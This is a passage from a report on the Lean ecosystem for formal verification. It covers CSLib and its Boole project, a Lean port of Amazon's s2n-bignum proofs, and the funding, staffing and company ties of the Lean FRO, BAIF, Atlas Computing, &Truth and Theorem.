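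The schedule has already slipped. In *Announcing CSLib* (Barrett, 2025), a forum thread from July 2025, a participant quotes slides that set early August as the deadline for a first definition of Boole. The definition was still not public later in August. In May 2026, Barrett's list of next steps included larger programs, realistic programming languages and more work on generating verification conditions.

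Barrett also sees the project as preparation for controlling advanced AI, and calls reasoning about code the "base camp" for the Everest of AI safety. In Barrett's view, AI agents could give each other proofs about their code, and even a superintelligent AI would be "bound by the formal framework". As with the manifesto's version of proof-carrying code, these guarantees would cover only code that has to pass a sound checker.

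### Redoing Amazon's proofs in Lean

One project built on CSLib is a port of s2n-bignum, Amazon's library for arithmetic on very large numbers. Its routines do the same kind of work as the Rust functions BAIF is verifying, but people and optimization programs have tuned them in the processor's own instructions. According to *s2n-bignum*, every function already has a computer-checked proof in HOL Light, an older proof assistant. There are separate versions for Intel-type and Arm processors.

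*Bignum-Lean*, the port's description, doesn't explain why anyone should redo finished proofs. One likely reason is that Lean can't directly use theorems from HOL Light. If the arithmetic were verified in Lean, its theorems could support proofs about elliptic curves and then about whole protocols, all checked by the same kernel. Other projects could also use the port's description of Arm instructions and its tactics for reasoning about them. The port is also a good test of Lean, because the developers know that the theorems are provable and can compare their definitions with the originals.

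Each specification has a precondition, a postcondition, and a "frame", which lists everything the program may change. Without a frame, a routine could calculate the right sum but also overwrite another program's data, and the proof would still succeed.

The plan has twelve phases, numbered 0 to 11, which follow the tutorials in the original library. Only phases 0 and 1 are marked complete. In phase 0, the developers verified a program of two instructions. A program of that size might add register *a* to register *b* and then subtract *a*, which should leave *b* unchanged even if the addition overflows. In phase 1, they split a longer program into pieces and proved each piece separately.

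Phases 2 to 4 cover branches, memory access and loops, and phase 5 covers arithmetic on numbers too long for one register. The later phases compare pairs of programs, for instance to show that a fast version gives the same results as a simple one. Support for Intel-type processors comes after these phases. The port therefore has the foundations for verifying machine code but none of the library's cryptographic routines. Reservoir's *bignum* page lists two versions, from December 2025 and April 2026.

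*Bignum-Lean* credits no AI system with any of the work. Porting the proofs should suit AI agents, since the HOL Light files provide each theorem and a proof to follow. Someone would still have to check that each translated theorem keeps its meaning. DeepMind's agents have since proved far larger theorems about Arm code for Signal. The port's developers might save time by using DeepMind's published description of the processor instead of extending their own.

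### Who runs CSLib

CSLib began as two projects, which merged in August 2025. In *cslib* (2025), Fabrizio Montesi of the University of Southern Denmark described collecting general definitions from the specialized projects of a research group there. Meanwhile, Barrett was organizing a larger effort with support from Amazon, Google DeepMind and the Lean FRO.

A steering committee of six raises money and sets the overall direction:

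- Clark Barrett, Stanford and Amazon
- Swarat Chaudhuri, Google DeepMind and the University of Texas at Austin
- Jim Grundy, Amazon
- Pushmeet Kohli, Google DeepMind
- Fabrizio Montesi, University of Southern Denmark
- Leonardo de Moura, Lean FRO and Amazon

Montesi is the only member without a listed position at Amazon or Google DeepMind. Boole also depends on Strata, a framework that Amazon developed. The two companies could therefore steer the project towards their own needs, but they couldn't stop others from using the existing code, because CSLib has a permissive open-source license.

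Montesi is also the lead maintainer and manages the code day to day. The white paper names two technical leads, Rademaker and Sorrachai Yingchareonthawornchai of ETH Zürich, and two maintainers for particular areas, Chris Henson and the Lean FRO's Kim Morrison. It gives AI tools "only an advisory role", and people review everything before it enters the library. Tau Ceti has the opposite policy. CSLib's rule will probably slow its growth, but the caution makes sense because a mistake in a shared definition would affect every project that uses it.

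Rademaker's listed employer changed during 2026. The February white paper lists Atlas Computing and the Getulio Vargas Foundation, a Brazilian university. Barrett's slides from 12 May replace Atlas with Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that works with donors on science projects. Rademaker is now Director of CSLib there and describes the library as "funded by Amazon and Google". The move left Atlas without its most visible link to CSLib. None of these sources explains it, though by then Atlas had turned from verification tools to founding other organizations.

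### Size and users

CSLib is still tiny compared with Mathlib. Ji (2026), in *CSLibPremiseBench*, counted 1,875 declarations (definitions, theorems and similar items) in the version for Lean 4.29.0. Ji used 801 of the theorems to test how well search programs find the earlier results that a proof needs. An AI prover must also find these results for the library to help it. A standard keyword search put an average of 52% of a theorem's relevant results in its top ten. Adding information about the library's structure didn't reliably improve on simpler methods.

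The 801 theorems also give a rough idea of what CSLib covers:

| Area | Theorems in Ji's test |
|---|---|
| Programming languages | 301 |
| Foundations | 227 |
| Computability | 161 |
| Logics | 99 |
| Algorithms | 13 |

Ji left out theorems whose proofs don't name another CSLib result, so the actual number for algorithms is probably higher. Even so, the white paper had promised many of the algorithms from a typical undergraduate course by the end of 2026, and CSLib was still far from that in May. For 2027, the paper promises that CSLib will help with at least one important discovery in computer science and with the complete verification of a substantial real system.

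*EconCSLib* (2026), a project to formalize research on economics and computation, has put off finishing several papers until CSLib and other libraries have more mature support for computational complexity.

The number of contributors is harder to determine, but Ecosyste.ms' *The Lean Computer Science Library (CSLib)* listed 79 forks in February 2026, which are personal copies of the code that people often make before proposing a change. Reservoir now lists 18 packages that depend on CSLib, up from 3 on an earlier version of its page. They include BAIF's FloatSpec, which verifies the approximate arithmetic that computers use for fractions, and several libraries for cryptographic proofs. The company &Truth also builds on CSLib. None of the packages' short descriptions mentions Boole, so for now other projects seem to use CSLib mainly for its theory.

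When Barrett announced the project, Shreyas Srinivas, a doctoral student working on algorithms, asked whether a single library for computer science made sense. Algorithms researchers and distributed systems researchers use very different models of a computer, and Srinivas expected separate projects to continue without CSLib. Two of the 18 packages are Srinivas's, one on algorithms and one on distributed graph algorithms. They remain separate libraries with their own models but now share CSLib's foundations.

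## Who pays, who works there, and their ties to companies

Amazon and Google pay for CSLib, and their employees fill most of its steering committee. The Lean FRO, BAIF and Atlas Computing depend mainly on donations, but some of their most important people also have company jobs or have left to start companies. Their announcements and tax filings contain more information about money than about staff.

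| | Lean FRO | BAIF | Atlas Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Nonprofit under Convergent Research, a Delaware nonprofit corporation | Tax-exempt foundation in Delaware | Nonprofit, founded in October 2023 |
| Named donors | Simons Foundation International, Sloan Foundation, Richard Merkin, Alex Gerko, Convergent Research; Amazon and Harmonic in 2026 | None in the summaries of its filings | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Protocol Labs, Schmidt Sciences |
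| Known amounts | $1.97 million from Sloan (2023), $5 million from Gerko (2025) | Revenue of $1.865 million (2023) and $125,000 (2024) | Nearly $1 million by launch; about $2.1 million in all on Open Collective |
| Staff | 20 engineers (June 2026) | No full-time employees in a 2024 listing; recruiting engineers by 2025 | Two at launch |
| Figures the announcements and filing summaries omit | Launch gifts from Simons and Merkin; Lean's share of Convergent's accounts | Size of each donation | Size of the Schmidt Sciences grant |

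### The Lean FRO's donors

When the Lean FRO launched in 2023, it thanked three donors without giving amounts: Simons Foundation International, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Richard Merkin. The Sloan Foundation's grants database entry *Convergent Research* lists $1,967,868 in 2023 for developing open-source proof-assistant software.

The largest gift with a published amount came in July 2025, when Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave $10 million, split equally between the Lean FRO and Mathlib. The Lean FRO's half is for making Lean easier to use and connecting formal mathematics with ordinary mathematical writing, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*. De Moura's January slides describe a three-year project with five engineers.

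These two gifts can't have paid for the whole organization. If the team of five uses up Gerko's $5 million in three years, each member costs about $333,000 a year. Convergent's average across all its FROs was lower. Intellispect's *Convergent Research Inc* reports 146 employees and $30.2 million of spending in 2023, or about $207,000 per employee. At those rates, 20 engineers cost between $4 million and $7 million a year, so the Sloan and Gerko gifts would cover them for less than two years. Employing them for five years would cost roughly $20–33 million, within the range Convergent expected an FRO to need. The rest has to come from the other donors and from Convergent, which Breitner lists among the funders.

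Convergent took in $72.4 million in 2024, spent $47.5 million and ended the year with net assets of $96.1 million across all of its FROs, according to ProPublica's *Convergent Research Inc*. At the end of 2023, donors had restricted the use of 89% of its net assets. Some of that may be for Lean, but if Lean's own gifts ran out, Convergent could not simply give it money donated for brain mapping.

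One of Convergent's largest donors is a fund belonging to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Wendy Schmidt. Granted AI's *Convergent Research Inc* puts the fund's gifts from 2022 to 2024 at $50.1 million. That is too high, because it counts two identical gifts of $9.2 million in 2022, when Convergent's entire revenue was $11.3 million. It also counts two gifts of $8 million in 2024, which could be the same mistake or two real payments, so the correct total is probably $33 million or $41 million. Good Ventures' *Convergent Research* lists another grant, of $1.1 million over two years, for May 2025. These gifts were for Convergent and its FROs in general, so they don't show how much reached Lean.

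In October, the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians deal with AI. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷* (2026), describes grants for workshops, conferences and similar activities at which mathematicians would check and try to understand AI-written results. OpenAI promised $5 million, plus access to its models and computing power. Anthropic's $5 million includes computing power and access to Claude, so only part of it is cash. The effort's announced purpose is not to maintain Lean, but if mathematicians use Lean for this checking, the Lean FRO could have more users to support without more income.

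### BAIF and Atlas

BAIF received most of its known income in 2023. Grantable's *Beneficial Ai Foundation* shows revenue of $1,865,000 that year and $125,000 in 2024. BAIF spent about $650,000 in each of those years and had $721,000 left at the end of 2024, enough for about 13 months at that rate.

More than half of the 2024 spending went to grants. Impala lists the recipients as the University of California, Berkeley, and the Good Ventures Foundation. The payment to Good Ventures is surprising because it is itself a large grantmaker, and Impala gives no reason for it. BAIF makes grants by invitation only.

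Tegmark was BAIF's president and treasurer in 2024, working two hours a week without pay, and Cause IQ listed the foundation as having no full-time employees. These records describe BAIF when it was a small grantmaker. Since then it has recruited engineers, developed VeriLib and paid for proof work on Signal. $721,000 would not have covered all that for long, so donors have probably given considerably more since 2024. BAIF filed its 2024 return on the form for private foundations, which typically have very few donors. If BAIF is still funded that way, the Signal work could depend on one or two people continuing to give.

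Atlas Computing raised nearly $1 million by its launch, mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and from Protocol Labs, Miyazono's former employer. Atlas had two staff, Miyazono and the software lead Daniel Windham, and no office. Windham had helped lead software development for STITCHES, a DARPA project for making separate systems work together. Schmidt Sciences later paid for the specification tool through its trustworthy AI programme, but its *Daniel Windham* page doesn't give the amount.

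Atlas appears to have raised a little over $1 million since its launch, based on the total on Open Collective. Each of the new organizations it wants to found is supposed to win a first grant of around $10 million.

### A few people in several places

Tom Kalil chaired Convergent's board in 2024 and is also chief executive of Renaissance Philanthropy. Both halves of Gerko's gift went to organizations that Kalil helps to lead, because the Lean FRO is part of Convergent and the new Mathlib Initiative started at Renaissance. Renaissance also employs Rademaker as director of CSLib and runs the AI for Math Fund, whose founding donor is Gerko's company. According to de Moura's slides, that fund provided $18 million for AI and mathematics in 2025, and 14 of the projects featured Lean.

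Schmidt funding supports both Convergent and Atlas, and Miyazono is a research fellow at Convergent. These overlaps make cooperation easier, but several of these projects could lose funding at once if a few donors lost interest in verification.

### De Moura's job at Amazon

Lean began at Microsoft Research, and its creator, de Moura, now works at Amazon Web Services (AWS). In January 2026 he was a senior principal applied scientist there. By October he was vice president and distinguished scientist, according to the interview *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026).

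De Moura is also one of the Lean FRO's three directors. Convergent Research lists the other two as Adam Marblestone, its own chief executive, and Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University. The Lean FRO also has five strategic advisers, including de Moura, Simone Severini of AWS and Lars Bergstrom of Google. Amazon employees therefore hold one of the three board seats and two of the five adviser positions.

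The tax filings don't show who pays for the time de Moura spends on Lean. Convergent's 2024 return lists seven paid officers and senior employees, and none of them works for the Lean FRO.

### &Truth and Theorem

Sebastian Ullrich, the Lean FRO's co-founder and head of engineering, took a second job at the verification company &Truth in October 2026. Ullrich (2026) announced joining as "Chief Lean Officer alongside my continued role at the Lean FRO" but did not say how much time would go to each job. Ullrich ended the announcement by inviting people to apply for jobs at &Truth.

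&Truth publicly announced itself the same day with $70 million in seed funding, about ten times the Sloan and Gerko gifts to the Lean FRO combined. TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs* names the founders as Clark Barrett, Ilya Sergey and Chris Hsu, a former investment executive. Barrett also sits on CSLib's steering committee, and Sergey verified the safety checker for the Move language with help from Claude.

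&Truth is building on Lean and CSLib to check code in many programming languages. It told reporters that its investors were leaders in AI safety and venture capital but did not name them, according to *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* (Kim, 2026). It also predicted that AI would make verification at least 100 times faster and that its own automation would make it another 100 times faster, so work that takes a person a year would take minutes. It published no benchmarks to support this. In Sergey's own Move project, AI made the work an estimated four or five times faster. Newer models have probably improved on that, but &Truth still has to show that the much larger gains it predicts are possible.

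Jason Gross had left Atlas the year before, within months of joining it, and then founded Theorem. Theorem worked with Anthropic on 123 open-source libraries, and the proofs cover 239 entry points, the functions that other programs call to use a library. Kim notes that the proofs apply only to compiled programs that run one task at a time on a RISC-V processor, and that they assume a model of how Linux behaves. Even with these limits, the work produced far more verified code than Atlas did with its specification tool.

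### The case that companies weaken the nonprofits

Very few people know Lean's internals well enough to change them safely, and the two who founded the Lean FRO now both have company jobs. Those companies could offer them more money or more interesting work. Convergent can pay well for a charity, and paid the heads of two other FROs about $340,000 each in 2024, but it can't offer shares in a start-up. If Ullrich spent even two days a week at &Truth, the Lean FRO would struggle to find someone to do the work he left undone. Atlas was more vulnerable because it had only part-time staff to continue the specification tool when Gross left.

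A shared tool's priorities can also shift towards its richest users. After its first year, the Lean FRO wrote that commercial users had "similar but slightly different needs that we also need to meet". In its year 4 plan, it cited requests from "customers" as a reason to include agent tools with every copy of Lean. Those customers seem to bring in little money, since all of Convergent's FROs together earned only $819,397 from services in 2024. SymM, which began at a Google hackathon, probably helped delay other work in year 3.

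De Moura has argued that a company selling both AI-written code and the tool that checks it has a conflict of interest. &Truth does not own Lean, but it now employs Ullrich, who leads Lean's engineering. Harmonic, Axiom and Math, Inc. also build on Lean and may compete with &Truth for some of the same work, so they have reason to care whether the Lean FRO prioritizes the features they need or the ones &Truth needs.

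### The case that companies help

Companies apply the tools to software that nonprofits would find hard to reach. The Lean team's June talk describes Anneal, a project by Google engineers who maintain the Rust library zerocopy. Anneal is for "unsafe" Rust, code in which programmers can switch off some of the compiler's protections. According to the talk, such code accounts for about two-thirds of vulnerabilities in Rust packages and libraries. Programmers usually explain in a comment why their unsafe code is safe, but nothing checks the explanation. With Anneal, they write the conditions in Lean inside those comments, then prove that the code meets them, using Aeneas to translate the code.

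Other firms are trying Lean outside software. Pramaana Labs turns questions about regulations or clinical protocols into formal claims, which its system tries to prove (SiliconANGLE, 2026). If a claim breaks a rule, the system identifies which one. The Lean FRO has never put much effort into such uses, but Pramaana's engineers may find faults in Lean that mathematicians would not.

Some people keep contributing to Lean after they leave its development team. The Lean FRO's *People* page lists 11 former members of the team, six with company affiliations and five at universities. One of them, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, led the search that found several more faults in the kernel in 2026. Mario Carneiro wrote the independent kernel lean4lean, and Avigad is on the board.

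So far there is more evidence of companies using and improving Lean than of companies steering its development to suit themselves. SymM came from a company's needs, but the Lean FRO also plans to use it in Aeneas, which would help BAIF. Agent tools are useful to anyone with a coding agent. Companies are also not the only influence on the plans. Gerko's gift pays for the first item in the year 4 roadmap, a set of writing and teaching tools mainly for mathematicians and teachers.

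Losing staff is the more serious worry. It has already damaged Atlas's specification project, and it could quickly damage the Lean FRO if either founder left. That would also harm companies that depend on Lean, which gives Amazon and &Truth some reason to let their employees keep working on Lean.

### What protects the public tools

Lean and CSLib are open source, so a company can't take away the code that people already have, but the licence does less to give users a say in Lean's future. If the Lean FRO began to favour one firm, others could copy the code and develop their own version. However, they would need specialists to maintain it, and Mathlib and other libraries would have to choose between the versions or support both.

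Users who suspect that Amazon or &Truth has interfered with Lean can check their proofs with the independent kernels. De Moura summarizes this in his slides as "Don't trust us. Verify." But the kernels can only check whether proofs are valid. They don't affect which features the Lean FRO builds first.

Marblestone and Avigad could outvote de Moura on the board. The Lean FRO's list of directors and advisers doesn't explain how they handle conflicts of interest. Conflict-of-interest rules usually bar directors from voting on matters that affect their employer. Such a rule would cover a contract with Amazon, for instance, but most of de Moura's and Ullrich's influence comes from everyday technical decisions that never reach the board. It would be more useful for the Lean FRO to publish its reasons for major changes in priorities and name the companies that asked for those changes.

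&Truth is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. It plans to release its basic libraries as open source. Sergey says trust should rest on "independently checkable proof, not any company's word, including ours". If &Truth keeps to this, its customers will be able to check its proofs without relying on the company, though it could still keep its best proof-writing AI to itself.

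Atlas wrote in its launch announcement that it might help create for-profit companies if they needed more capital, but that as a nonprofit it expected to make its own designs available to anyone who followed good safety practices. That commitment covers what Atlas owns, but not the knowledge people take with them when they leave.

The planned Lean Foundation was supposed to become Lean's new owner and its most important protection. The plan appears in Sloan's grant record but not in the Lean FRO's current roadmap. Foundations like those behind Rust and Linux usually give their largest corporate members seats on the board. If the Lean Foundation did the same, Lean would depend more on companies as a group but less on Amazon, and competitors such as Harmonic and &Truth would have a formal way to object if the project favoured one of them.
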